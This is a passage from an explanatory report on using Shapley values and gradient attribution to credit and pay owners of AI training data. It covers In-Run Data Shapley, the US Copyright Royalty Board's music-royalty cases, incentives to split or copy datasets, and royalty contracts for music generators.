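Ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients in a batch. Finding individual gradients would require a separate backward pass (the layer-by-layer calculation of gradients) for each example, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this with what they call a ghost dot-product. A typical layer multiplies a list of inputs $a$ by a matrix of weights. For one example, the gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $k$ is $a_jb_k$, where $b_k$ is the rate at which the loss changes with output $k$. The dot product between the gradients of $x$ and $z$ in this layer is therefore

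$$\sum_{j,k}(a^x_jb^x_k)(a^z_jb^z_k)=(a^x\cdot a^z)(b^x\cdot b^z).$$

The backward pass already produces the lists $a$ and $b$. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the program can multiply two short dot products together instead of forming two gradients of 2.4 million numbers each. It repeats this for every layer and adds the results.

This is more complicated for text because each example has a separate pair of lists for every word or word fragment, and the program compares each position in $x$ with each position in $z$. For texts of length $L$, this saves memory only in layers with more than $2L^2$ weights, or about 2.1 million for the length of 1,024 used in the experiments. In smaller layers, forming the gradients directly takes less memory.

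The program includes $x$ in the backward pass with the batch but leaves it out of the parameter update, so the model does not learn from the output for which credit is being assigned. The second-order version needs only one extra backward pass per step, because the product of $H_t$ with the summed gradients is the same for every example in the batch.

The table shows the speed of training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on one A100 GPU.

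| Method | Training texts per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order values add 8% to the training time, and second-order values make it 2.2 times as long. The paper puts the speed-up over separate gradients at more than 30 times, but these figures give speed-ups of 17 and 19 times. In the 2024 version of the paper, training GPT-2 Small to reasonable convergence took about four days. Crediting one output would add about eight hours to that run, while a thousand such runs would take 11 years on the same GPU.

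### How accurate the values are

The main accuracy test compared the formulas with permutation sampling within a single training step. At step 3,500 of a GPT-2 run on the Pile, Wang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of the 16 texts in the batch from 1,000 random orders. First-order values had a typical error of about 0.0003. When they doubled the learning rate, the rank correlation with the sampled values was 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.005, far above the usual range for such models. Adding the second-order term made no notable difference to accuracy.

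This test shows that the formulas work for the small game at each step, but not whether the totals match the values from retraining. No experiment on a language model makes that comparison. The closest evidence comes from an image classifier trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of them deliberately mislabelled. A good method should give the mislabelled pictures lower values. The table shows how often the mislabelled picture got the lower value in a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled picture. Guessing would score 50%.

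| Method | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley values | 76% |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first and second order | 68% |
| Influence functions | 65% |
| Shapley values from 1,000 retrained models | 58% |

The retraining baseline was weak. With 1,000 pictures as players, 1,000 models are enough for only one complete ordering of the pictures, so the baseline's score mostly reflects the small sample size.

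Another experiment tested whether low-valued text harms training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps, removed the 16% of texts with negative values and trained a new model on the rest. The new model reached the same loss on test data in about 25% fewer steps. Some of the removed texts contained only blank spaces or strings of digits. Others looked normal and probably got negative values because they differed from the texts used to measure the loss.

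### Paraphrased text and copyright

Wang, Mittal and colleagues connect one of their experiments to copyright. It tested whether a training text still earns credit when an output shares its subject but not its wording. They had GPT-4 write progressively less similar versions of three training texts, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their value for each version. The table gives the average rank of the original, where 1 is the highest. BM25 is a standard search formula that compares texts by the words they share.

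| Version of the original | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a related topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

One original was a Wikipedia passage about a band that recruited new musicians. Its related-topic version was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that owners should be compensated when their work influences an output, even if the output does not closely resemble it.

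The result supports the idea that influence extends beyond copying, but it does not show how much any owner should be paid. A rank of 146 out of 320,000 is in the top 0.05%, but most values were close to zero, so the share at that rank could be tiny. The ranks are averages over only three originals. GPT-4 wrote the test texts, so they were not outputs of the model whose training data was credited. The 2024 version describes the corpus as the Pile with all copyrighted content removed, although one of the originals was a CNN news article.

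In-Run values did less well in a test closer to crediting owners. Wang, Mittal and colleagues took texts from each of the Pile's 16 domains and counted how many of the 1,000 highest-valued training texts came from the same domain. BM25 found more same-domain texts than either In-Run version in 11 of the 16 domains. BM25 did best for legal opinions, probably because they share distinctive vocabulary.

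### Models trained with Adam

The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most large models, including the GPT-2 and Pythia models in these experiments, are trained with an optimiser called Adam or a variant of it. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of past gradients by a measure of their recent size. The formulas therefore assign credit for a different update from the one made in training.

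*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam and approximates it so that the ghost method still works. On GPT-2 Small, the approximation ran at 95% of normal training speed with almost no extra memory. Its values correlated above 0.99 with the effects of actual one-step Adam updates. The plain formula reached 0.84 in the same comparison, although the paper gives 0.74 and 0.11 elsewhere. The 0.11 apparently comes from comparing separate runs.

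Ding and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test on DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, using about 1,000 training texts. For new text on a related topic, the Adam version ranked the original 69th on average, and the plain version ranked it 233rd. Even when the test text contained part of the original word for word, the plain version ranked the original only 166th. In the earlier experiment, the plain version had ranked the original first out of 320,000, so that result does not hold for every training set-up.

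They also estimated Shapley values by retraining, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. They conclude that data has no value independent of the optimiser, because the correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06. That is plausible, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it. Wang and Jia's experiment showed that the values of single examples can be almost uncorrelated even between runs with the same training method, so noise could account for most of the disagreement.

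Adam also makes it harder to divide credit by step, because it updates the parameters using a running average of gradients. With the settings in the GPT-2 experiments, nine tenths of that average comes from earlier batches, so an example continues to move the parameters after its batch has passed. Ding and colleagues treat the contribution from earlier batches as fixed when they value a step, which seems to leave these delayed effects uncredited.

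### Credit for one run

Retraining measures what the training procedure would produce from each coalition. In-Run Data Shapley measures what each example did during the run that actually took place. Suppose the three-owner example is a run with three steps, first on A's data, then B's, then C's, and the loss on the output falls by 6, 1 and 2. The two methods then assign different utilities to the same coalitions:

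| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from the start | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Sum over the actual steps | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

In the second row, B's data is worth only 1 without A's, because B's step still begins from a model that has learned from A. The In-Run values are 6, 1 and 2, the same as permutation sampling would give from the single order A, B, C, whereas retraining gives 3.5, 3.5 and 2. Real training mixes the owners' data across thousands of batches, which should bring A's and B's values much closer together, but training on one collection after another would bring back the gap.

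Wang, Mittal and colleagues observed such an effect of timing, with average values shrinking towards zero as training went on. For a mathematical test text, general web pages had positive values for the first few steps, then negative ones, and ended near zero. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) also criticizes attribution methods that ignore the order of the data, and defines a leave-one-out score for a specific run.

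One reason to credit the actual run is that it produced the model that earns the money. Another is that anyone who repeats the calculation on the same run gets the same values. It also avoids having to decide whether a model retrained on a small coalition should use the learning rate and batch size that suit the full dataset. But as with a fixed random seed, a different run would give different values, so an owner could lose income because training happened to process a competitor's similar work first.

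If the payment is meant to reflect what the developer would have lost without an owner's licence, retraining comes closer to measuring that loss. It also fits the royalty scheme, whose utility is an average over training runs.

### Outputs that arrive after training

The main obstacle for royalties is that the formula needs the gradient of the output at every training step, but users pay for outputs only after training has finished. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* identifies needing test data before training as one of the method's key limitations.

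A developer could choose representative outputs before training, such as a sample of those that users bought from the previous model. Tracking 100 outputs along with a batch of 16 texts would multiply the number of texts processed at each step by more than seven. The developer could estimate just the average credit over the sample by drawing one output at random for each step, because the values add up over steps and outputs. Like the painters' values, these averages could support a fixed annual fund but not a separate payment for each new output.

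Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at several points in training and using them to compute the gradient products when an output arrives. They warn that the results can depend heavily on which checkpoints the developer keeps, and that it is unclear how to choose them. In their test with mislabelled pictures, LESS, a method that used five checkpoints, ordered 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for In-Run values. LESS also compresses the gradients, so the checkpoints may not be the only reason for its lower score.

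The training gradients take far more storage than the checkpoints. One gradient of GPT-2 Small takes about half a gigabyte, so those of 320,000 texts would take 160 terabytes per checkpoint. Compressing each to 2,048 numbers, as LESS did in that test, reduces this to 2.6 gigabytes. Because first-order values add up across texts, the developer could instead store one full-size summed gradient per owner, which would take about 130 gigabytes for 258 owners.

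The computation is no longer negligible either, because finding the training gradients requires another pass through the whole dataset for each checkpoint. If the original training made only one pass, five checkpoints would take roughly as much computation as five training runs. After that, each new output would need only one backward pass per checkpoint and a dot product for each owner.

Another way to value data for new cases is to train a second model to predict the Shapley values. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) does this for supervised learning. Its predictor returns the values for a new test case in one pass, without retraining the original model. The paper leaves generative models to future work because retraining them takes a lot of computation and a reasonable utility is hard to design.

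Other recent work on language models also does not yet credit generated text. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* uses the FreeShap approximation to value fine-tuning data for BERT and Llama-2-7B. Its tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing. The alignment method described earlier avoids training a model for every coalition, but it still trains one for each source.

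### Credit for retrieved documents

Generative search allows a different kind of credit. The system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer from them. The players are the retrieved documents, and a coalition is a subset that the system puts in the prompt. Evaluating a coalition takes a call to the model instead of a training run. But ten documents have 1,024 coalitions, which is far too many calls to make for every search.

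Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, reduce the number of evaluations by choosing a utility with a simple structure, called max-sum. It adds up several parts, and each part depends only on the best document available for it:

$$v(S)=\sum_k\max_{i\in S}r_{ik}.$$

The score $r_{ik}$ can be read as how well document $i$ supports point $k$ of the answer. By linearity, each point can be treated as its own game. If three documents score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on one point, all three provide the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. The better two share the next 0.3, and the best document alone gets the last 0.3. Their Shapley values are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.55. For ten documents and five points, 50 scores are enough to calculate exact values for this utility.

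Patel and colleagues tested the method on the question-answering datasets HotPotQA, MuSiQUE and MS MARCO. Its attributions were about as good as those from exact Shapley computation, and it used as little as a ninth of the resources that the best earlier methods needed for the same accuracy.

The saving depends on a max-sum utility accurately describing the answer's quality. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. Two documents name the director, a third gives the birthplace, and the answer is worth 1 if it includes both facts and 0 otherwise. The third document's Shapley value is then 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each. A max-sum utility that counts each fact as half of the answer gives the third document only 1/2, even though no other document could replace it, and gives the others 1/4 each.

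These values also leave out the training data, because they measure only what the documents in the prompt add to a trained model's answer. If the model learned the director's birthplace from a newspaper in its training data, removing that newspaper's article from the prompt may not change the answer, and the article would then earn nothing. The newspaper would have contributed only through training, so a developer who paid only for retrieved text would not pay for that contribution.

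## Who counts as an owner: the US Copyright Royalty Board and split data sets

Every method so far starts from a fixed list of owners. The choice of whom to list affects both how much computation is needed and what each owner is paid. US regulators faced this choice when they used the Shapley value to set music royalties. There were so few players that the computation was trivial, but the experts could not agree on who the players were.

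### From a small dispute to song royalties

The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges in the Library of Congress, sets the price of compulsory licences, which let a company use a copyrighted work without the owner's consent if it pays the set rate. According to a 2024 article in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, the Board's interest in the Shapley value began with a minor case in 2015. Two groups claimed the last 827,842 dollars that cable companies had paid to retransmit religious television programmes in 1999. The Board gave them 71.3% and 28.7%, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2015). Neither side had proposed a Shapley calculation or supplied the evidence for one, but the Board called the Shapley value "the optimal measure" of relative value in such cases.

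Economists acted on the Board's hint in its next case on song royalties. A streaming service needs rights to the song, usually from a music publisher, and to the recording, usually from a record label. The Board sets a rate for the song, while labels freely negotiate the rate for the recording. Joshua Gans and Richard Watt, who testified for the songwriters and publishers, and Leslie Marx, who testified for Spotify, all used Shapley analysis or something close to it. Robert Willig later did so in another case.

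The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2019) describes a method in which an economist starts with what listeners pay, subtracts each party's costs other than royalties, and divides the remaining surplus among the parties by Shapley value. Each party receives its costs plus its share of the surplus.

One of Marx's models had four players: the song owners, the recording owners, the streaming services, and other distributors such as satellite radio. The Board remarked that dividing each group of rights holders in two would raise the number of orders in which players can arrive from 24 to 720 and make the model less tractable. That concern seems exaggerated, because the 720 orders involve only 64 coalitions, and an economist can calculate their values from revenue and cost estimates without training any AI models.

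### What the economists disagreed about

Marx's other model combined labels and publishers into a single player, because many of them have the same parent companies. In both models, she treated all the streaming services as one player, to offset the market power of the rights holders. Gans and Watt objected that real services compete with one another, so combining them inflates their share.

As a simplified example, suppose streaming yields a surplus of 120 only if every rights holder and at least one service take part. The services are interchangeable, and there are no other distributors.

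| Players in the model | Rights holders' total | Services' total |
|---|---|---|
| One combined rights holder, one service | 60 | 60 |
| Label, publisher, one service | 80 | 40 |
| Label, publisher, three competing services | 108 | 12 |

In the last row, a service adds value only if it arrives after both rights holders and before the other two services. That happens in one in 30 of the possible orders, so each service gets 4. The surplus and the industry are the same in all three rows, but the services' share falls from a half to a tenth.

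The Copyright Royalty Board saw no need to combine labels and publishers. It accepted that modeling a single streaming service was consistent with Shapley analysis, noting that Gans had done the same in an Australian case and Watt in an article on radio.

The label and the publisher have equal values in both rows where they are separate, because neither can be replaced. Gans relied on this symmetry when he assumed that labels and publishers should earn equal profits from streaming. He calculated that labels, which have higher costs, would then need 2.5 times the publishers' royalties. At the prevailing rates, labels received about 5.7 times as much. Marx and Watt also found that the ratio should fall, but the three experts disagreed on how far. Watt used Marx's data, but his ratio differed so much from hers that the Board gave it no weight.

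To turn such results into a rate, let $R$ be the fraction of revenue that should go to labels and publishers together, and let labels receive $k$ times as much as publishers. The publishers' rate is then

$$\frac{R}{1+k}.$$

The Board raised the rate from 10.5% of revenue to 15.1%, to be phased in by 2022. The new rate combined Gans's ratio of 2.5 with Marx's highest estimate of $R$. The published decision redacts that estimate, but the formula implies that it was about 53%. Gans was an expert for the publishers and Marx for the services, and they had modelled the industry differently.

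### What the court upheld

According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), the Board took Marx's highest figure for total royalties as its lower limit because it found that she had overstated the services' costs and understated their revenue. It took Watt's lowest figure as its upper limit because he had presented it in rebuttal and Marx had no chance to respond. These limits gave a range of 11.8% to 18.3% for the publishers' rate.

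The court accepted this use of several experts' work. But it sent the rates back to the Board because the Board had not given the streaming services fair notice of the new rate structure or properly explained why it rejected an earlier settlement as a benchmark. The *Regulation* article reports that the court found this approach to pricing "well within the Board's discretion". In the opinion, those words refer only to the cautious weighing of evidence that led the Board to treat Watt's lowest figure as a ceiling, so the ruling is weaker support for Shapley pricing than the article suggests.

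The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) kept the 15.1% rate, the main number from the Shapley analyses. It took everything else, including the rate structure, from the earlier negotiated settlement.

### Hold-out power and the renovation example

Watt argues that the Shapley value removes hold-out power. In a real negotiation, a supplier whom nobody can replace may wait until everyone else has agreed and then demand nearly the whole surplus. Under the Shapley value, each supplier comes last in only some of the orders. With one label, one publisher and one service, the label gets 40 of the 120, however hard it might have bargained. The Copyright Royalty Board agreed that the method removes hold-out power but noted that market power was a separate problem, which Marx had tried to correct by combining the services.

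The Cato Institute article argues that the Board should abandon the method. Its first objection is that the results depend heavily on how the modeller groups the parties, and it gives the example of a flat renovation worth 120 dollars:

- If the job needs a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker, each gets 40 dollars.
- If it also needs an estate agent to market the flat, each of the four gets 30.
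- If the painter becomes a lead painter and two assistants, all necessary, there are six players with 20 each. The painting side now gets 60 dollars instead of 30 for the same work.

Splitting one side can also reduce its share. If any one of the three painters could do the whole job alone, each would get only 2 dollars, and the decorator, furniture maker and agent would get 38 each. The effect of a split depends on whether the new players need one another or can replace one another.

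This objection is strong because the Shapley formula does not determine which grouping is right. According to the article, the method is acceptable for friends who share a taxi, where nobody disputes the number of riders. But a song may have several writers, a singer, a publisher and a label, each with an interest in how the modeller counts them.

The second objection is that the method takes the players and their contributions as given, while copyright law exists to influence what people do. The Board also controlled only the payment to publishers, and their Shapley share may not be fair if labels can charge more than their own. Watt predicted that labels would accept less once publishers' rates rose, leaving total royalties almost unchanged. One of the three judges dissented, partly because labels might keep their rates high or start their own streaming services.

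The article also gives a reason to doubt that Shapley values describe real markets. It uses an example from Gans's testimony, in which two sellers each have a right-hand glove and a third has the only left-hand one. The Shapley value gives each right-glove seller a sixth of the value of a pair, although in a market one would make the sale and the other would earn nothing. This objection is weaker for training data, because a developer who trains on two similar archives has used both, so paying both owners is not strange.

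### Grouping artists to save computation

Grouping owners is the simplest way to reduce the computation for training data. If eight agencies represented the 258 painters, calculating exact shares would require evaluating 256 coalitions instead of $2^{258}$. Grouping songwriters under publishers, or authors under collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many members, would also reduce the number of coalitions. Each agency would still have to divide its payment among its members by some other rule.

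Grouping doesn't change anyone's total if owners interact only in pairs. In the three-owner example, A and B each have a value of 3.5, and they would have a value of 7 as a single player. But suppose again that the full coalition has a utility of 12 instead of 9.

| Grouping | A and B together | C | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate owners | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| A and B under one label | 8.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

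The extra 3 requires all three archives. As separate owners, A and B together receive two thirds of it, but as one label they receive half. C gains 0.5 from the merger, though it took no part in it. A developer who decides the grouping can therefore shift money between owners without changing the model or the data.

### When splitting pays

Owners can also split one collection by registering parts of it under different names. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest and leave manipulation to future work, though they warn that an owner might pad a collection with uncopyrighted or AI-generated pictures. Lee and colleagues study splitting, which they call a shell company attack.

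They prove when it works for data drawn at random from one source. Let $d(s)$ be the average amount that one more item adds to the utility of $s$ randomly drawn items. An owner gains on average by splitting a collection in two if, for every $s$,

$$d(s)-d(s+1)>d(s+1)-d(s+2).$$

Returns diminish when each further item adds less than the one before. Suppose the first item adds 8, the second 4 and the third 2, and that one owner holds two items and another holds one. The larger owner adds 12 when arriving first and 6 when arriving last, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. The smaller owner's is 5. If the larger owner registers its two items separately, each of the three items has a value of 4.67, so the larger owner receives 9.33 in total and the smaller one 4.67.

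Diminishing returns of this kind are common in machine learning, so the incentive to split a data set is realistic. They also discourage merging, because a collecting society counted as one player would tend to receive less than its members would separately. Members might refuse to join unless the savings in computation made up for the loss.

### The Faithful Group Shapley Value

Lee and colleagues block the attack with a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires a group's value to stay the same however the other data is grouped. Only one rule satisfies this axiom together with their versions of the usual four. It treats every item as a player and gives each owner the sum of their items' Shapley values. This sum is the Faithful Group Shapley Value.

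By faithfulness, a group's value stays the same when all the other data is split into single items. If the group itself is then split into single items, the outside items keep their values by faithfulness, and the total stays the same by efficiency. The group's value must therefore equal the sum of its items' values, and the usual axioms fix those values as the items' Shapley values.

In the example with three items, the larger owner receives 9.33 whether or not it splits. The rule removes the incentive to split by paying everyone as if they had already split completely. Small owners receive less than under the ordinary group value, which gave the smaller owner 5. The protection also assumes that nobody can divide an item further. The axiom doesn't cover changes to the list of items, such as a photographer cutting one picture into four crops or a publisher submitting an article as separate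 paragraphs.

Estimating the value this way takes far more computation than treating each owner as one player, because the number of players is now the number of items. Lee and colleagues avoid estimating each item separately. If a group holds $g$ of the $m$ items, its value is

$$\frac{g}{m}\,v(N)+\sum_{s=1}^{m-1}T(s).$$

The first term gives every item an equal share. The corrections $T(s)$ depend on whether coalitions of $s$ items do better when they contain more of the group's data. Most random coalitions contain roughly the group's overall proportion of items, so for larger coalitions a single comparison is enough:

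$$T(s)\approx\frac{m}{m-1}\cdot\frac gm\left(1-\frac gm\right)\Delta(s).$$

Here $\Delta(s)$ is the average change in utility when one of the group's items replaces an outsider's item in a typical coalition. The method estimates it from pairs of models that differ only in that item, so some of the random variation cancels. For small coalitions, it averages over every possible mix instead.

The original three-owner example shows how the terms combine when A, B and C each hold one item. A's equal share of the total utility of 9 is 3. A's utility alone is 6, which is 2 more than the average for B and C alone, and a third of that difference adds 0.67. Pairs that include A average 7.5, which is 0.5 less than the pair without A, and a third of that difference subtracts 0.17. A's Shapley value is therefore 3.5.

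If the error tolerance and the group's share of the data are fixed, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to $m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimating each item's value separately and adding up the results would require a number of evaluations that grows with $m^2$, because the errors for a group's items can accumulate. The guarantee assumes that utility is bounded, which a log-probability is not, and that removing one item from a coalition of $s$ items changes the utility by at most a constant divided by $s$.

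Protection against splitting takes more computation than grouping saved, because even the improved method needs at least two models for each coalition size. For the 120 logo images in Lee and colleagues' experiment, that means at least 238 models to value one brand, compared with 16 for exact values of all four brands as single players. For 5,000 paintings, the method would need about 10,000 models to value one painter, ten times as many as Lin and colleagues used for all 258 painters.

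Small coalitions are also a problem because a model trained on three pictures may produce nothing meaningful. Lee and colleagues suggest padding them to a minimum size with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels. Ignoring small coalitions would break the axioms.

### Experiments with split logos and patient groups

In the logo experiment described earlier, Google and Sprite each split their images into sets of 20 and 10. Under the ordinary royalty shares, both then received more than Vodafone, even for logos generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". The faithful shares stayed stable, but their exact values cannot change with the grouping, so this stability mainly shows that two samples were enough to keep the estimates from moving much and doesn't show that the shares were correct.

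Lee and colleagues tested the effect of grouping on records of 442 diabetes patients, which they used to predict how the disease would progress over a year. They grouped the patients in seven ways, using sex, age, body mass index and combinations of these, and added up the values for each age group. With ordinary group values, the young, middle-aged and old patients each ranked first under at least one grouping, so the choice of players can change a ranking even when every party is honest. With the faithful values, the young always ranked first.

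### Copies under a second name

The Faithful Group Shapley Value does not stop an owner from submitting the same data twice, because a copy adds a new item. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, in their work on "replication robust" payments, established the result mentioned earlier that the Banzhaf value discourages self-copying under diminishing returns. Lee and colleagues note that this result also applies to leave-one-out scores.

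The three-owner example shows how A's royalty share changes if A enters its whole archive again under a second name. The last two columns divide each value by the sum of all the values, as the royalty scheme does.

| Rule | A's value before | A's two values after | A's share before | A's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3.5 | 4.33 | 39% | 48% |
| Banzhaf | 3.5 | 3.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

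Under the Shapley value, A gains entirely at the expense of B, whose value falls from 3.5 to 2.67. The Banzhaf value keeps A's total at 3.5, as the theorem implies, but B's value falls from 3.5 to 2.25 and the sum of all the values drops from 9 to 7.75. If the developer divides each value by that smaller sum to set shares, A's share still rises. The Banzhaf value prevents A from gaining only if the developer pays the values directly, at a fixed price per unit, and accepts that they don't add up to the utility of the full model. Both replication-robust rules violate the efficiency axiom.

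Leave-one-out scores deter A from duplicating its own archive, but an infringer who uploads that archive reduces A's score, and so its income, to zero. The infringer would take half of A's 3.5 under the Banzhaf value, and A and the infringer would each get 2.17 under the Shapley value.

Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating any values, and they say that defending against both splitting and copying is still an open problem for general utilities. Removing duplicates works for exact copies, but a developer would also have to recognise edited copies and determine who owned the original. No utility function contains the owner's identity, so the developer would need ownership records.

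## Payment on uncertain scores: music catalogues and developer incentives

A developer that has a list of owners and an estimated score for each must still decide how much of their pay should depend on those scores. *What's a Credit Worth?* treats this as a contract design problem and derives a formula for a royalty rate that falls as the scores become less accurate. It then measures the scores' accuracy for two music generators. Under this formula, fixed fees are preferable for nearly all creators at the scores' current accuracy.

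### Why a profit-seeking platform prefers a fixed fee

In the model, a music platform pays each creator a fixed fee $f$ for their catalogue plus a royalty $\rho v$, where $\rho$ is the royalty rate and $v=\hat a\pi$. Here $\pi$ is the platform's revenue over a billing period, such as a month, and $\hat a$ is the catalogue's measured contribution. The true contribution is $a^*$. Both contributions are relative to their averages, so the royalty raises a creator's pay when the measured contribution is above average and lowers it when it is below.

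The informativeness of the score is

$$I=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a,a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)}.$$

This is the slope of the line that best predicts true contribution from measured contribution. If it is 0.2, a score that is 10 points higher indicates a true contribution only 2 points higher on average. When the score equals the true contribution plus independent noise, informativeness depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance of the true contribution divided by that of the noise:

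$$I=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}.$$

Creators in the model dislike unpredictable income. A contract is worth

$$f+\rho\,\mathbb E[v]-\frac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2\operatorname{Var}(v)$$

to a creator whose risk aversion is $\alpha$. The creator signs only if this is at least $\bar U$, the value of their best alternative. A platform that adds a royalty must therefore raise the fixed fee to make up for the risk. If it offers the lowest fee the creator will accept, its expected profit is

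$$\mathbb E[\pi a^*]-\bar U-\frac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2\operatorname{Var}(v).$$

The platform's profit is highest when $\rho=0$. This is true even with perfect attribution, because true contributions also vary from month to month and the platform has to pay the creator for bearing that risk. A royalty therefore needs some justification other than the platform's profit.

### The benchmark royalty rate

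The paper's justification is that pay should rise and fall with true contribution. Its benchmark rate maximises

$$\rho\operatorname{Cov}(v,a^*\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2\operatorname{Var}(v).$$

The first term rewards the link between pay and contribution, and the second penalises risk. Setting the derivative with respect to $\rho$ to zero gives $\rho=\operatorname{Cov}(v,a^*\pi)/(\alpha\operatorname{Var}(v))$. If revenue is independent of the scores, it cancels, and the rate is

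$$\rho^*=\frac{I}{\alpha},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The absolute rate is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the unit of money. The first term is in squared dollars, while the second, as in the creator's utility, is in dollars. Counting the same money in cents would divide $\alpha$ by 100 and multiply the royalty rate by 100, unless the designer also changed the weight on the first term. Away from the limits of 0 and 1, the comparison with perfect attribution doesn't depend on the unit, because the benchmark rate is always a fraction $I$ of the rate that perfect scores would justify.

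In this model, the fixed fee adjusts so that the creator's contract is always worth $\bar U$, which means the scores do not determine how much the creator earns on average either. The Shapley royalty share, by contrast, divides the owners' money according to the scores.

### How estimation error changes the rate

The table shows how the benchmark rate falls as the error grows, for a creator with a risk aversion of 2, the value the paper uses for its main results. It gives the error's standard deviation as a multiple of the true contribution's.

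| Error | Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.4% |

The last row roughly matches the accuracy of music attribution today. Suppose a catalogue contributes 1,000 dollars more than usual in one month, and that this is one standard deviation of its true contribution. With perfect scores and a rate of 50%, the creator would receive an extra 500 dollars. At today's accuracy and a rate of 2.4%, they would receive an extra 24 dollars on average, with a random error of about 106 dollars. Keeping the rate at 50% would pay the same 500 dollars on average, but with a random error of more than 2,200 dollars.

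For estimates based on sampled coalitions, the table can be used to budget computation. The variance of the sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of random orders, so raising the ratio from 0.05 to 1 takes 20 times as many orders, and raising it from 0.05 to 4 takes 80 times as many. Gradient attribution also has systematic errors, which more computation may not remove.

### Twenty-two catalogues of recorded music

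To measure informativeness, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model that generates audio, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They trained 22 more models, each without one artist's catalogue. The full model generated 200 clips. They measured an artist's true contribution to a clip as the increase in loss on that clip when they left the artist's catalogue out of training. Leaving out a catalogue raised the loss in 97.6% of the 4,400 artist-clip pairs.

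The researchers compared these contributions with scores from two gradient attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK.

| | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median size of the scale factor | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores had the wrong sign | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

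The scale factor is the change in score for each unit of true contribution. The two methods rank artists about equally well, but their scale factors differ about 1,500-fold. A contract that multiplied the raw scores by the same royalty rate would pay very different amounts depending on the method.

If the sign is wrong, an artist's scores tend to fall when their true contribution rises, so they would earn less in royalties from the clips that depended on them more. One artist with this problem under EKFAC had a catalogue of 31 classical tracks, the most uniform in genre of the 22 catalogues. Under D-TRAK, a 31-track classical catalogue, apparently the same one, was the only one with scores accurate enough for a royalty, and only if the artist's risk aversion was 1 or less.

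A developer can correct both the scale and the sign of the scores by dividing them by the scale factor. But estimating that factor requires models retrained without each catalogue, and a developer who has those models could base payments directly on the measured contributions.

After this correction, the median signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05, and neither method justified a royalty-based contract for any of the 22 artists at a risk aversion of 2. The researchers estimate that closing half of the welfare gap between no attribution and perfect attribution would take a 25- to 40-fold improvement, bringing the median ratio to about 1. That target may be too strict. They model the loss as proportional to $(1-I)^2$, which halves at a ratio of 0.41 if the variance of the scores stays fixed. A ratio of 0.41 is still about eight times the present median.

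### One hundred catalogues of symbolic music

The second experiment used symbolic music, which represents notes and chords instead of sound. The researchers fine-tuned the Anticipatory Music Transformer, a language model for music, on melodies and harmonies by 100 artists from the TheoryTab collection. They generated 500 outputs per model and again measured the effect of removing each catalogue, this time comparing it with scores from LoGra and TRAK.

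LoGra clearly did better than TRAK, but neither was accurate enough to justify a royalty for any artist. Typical signal-to-noise ratios were about 0.1, below the threshold of 1. The two methods' scales differed by a factor of about $10^{13}$.

### The reference standard is not a Shapley value

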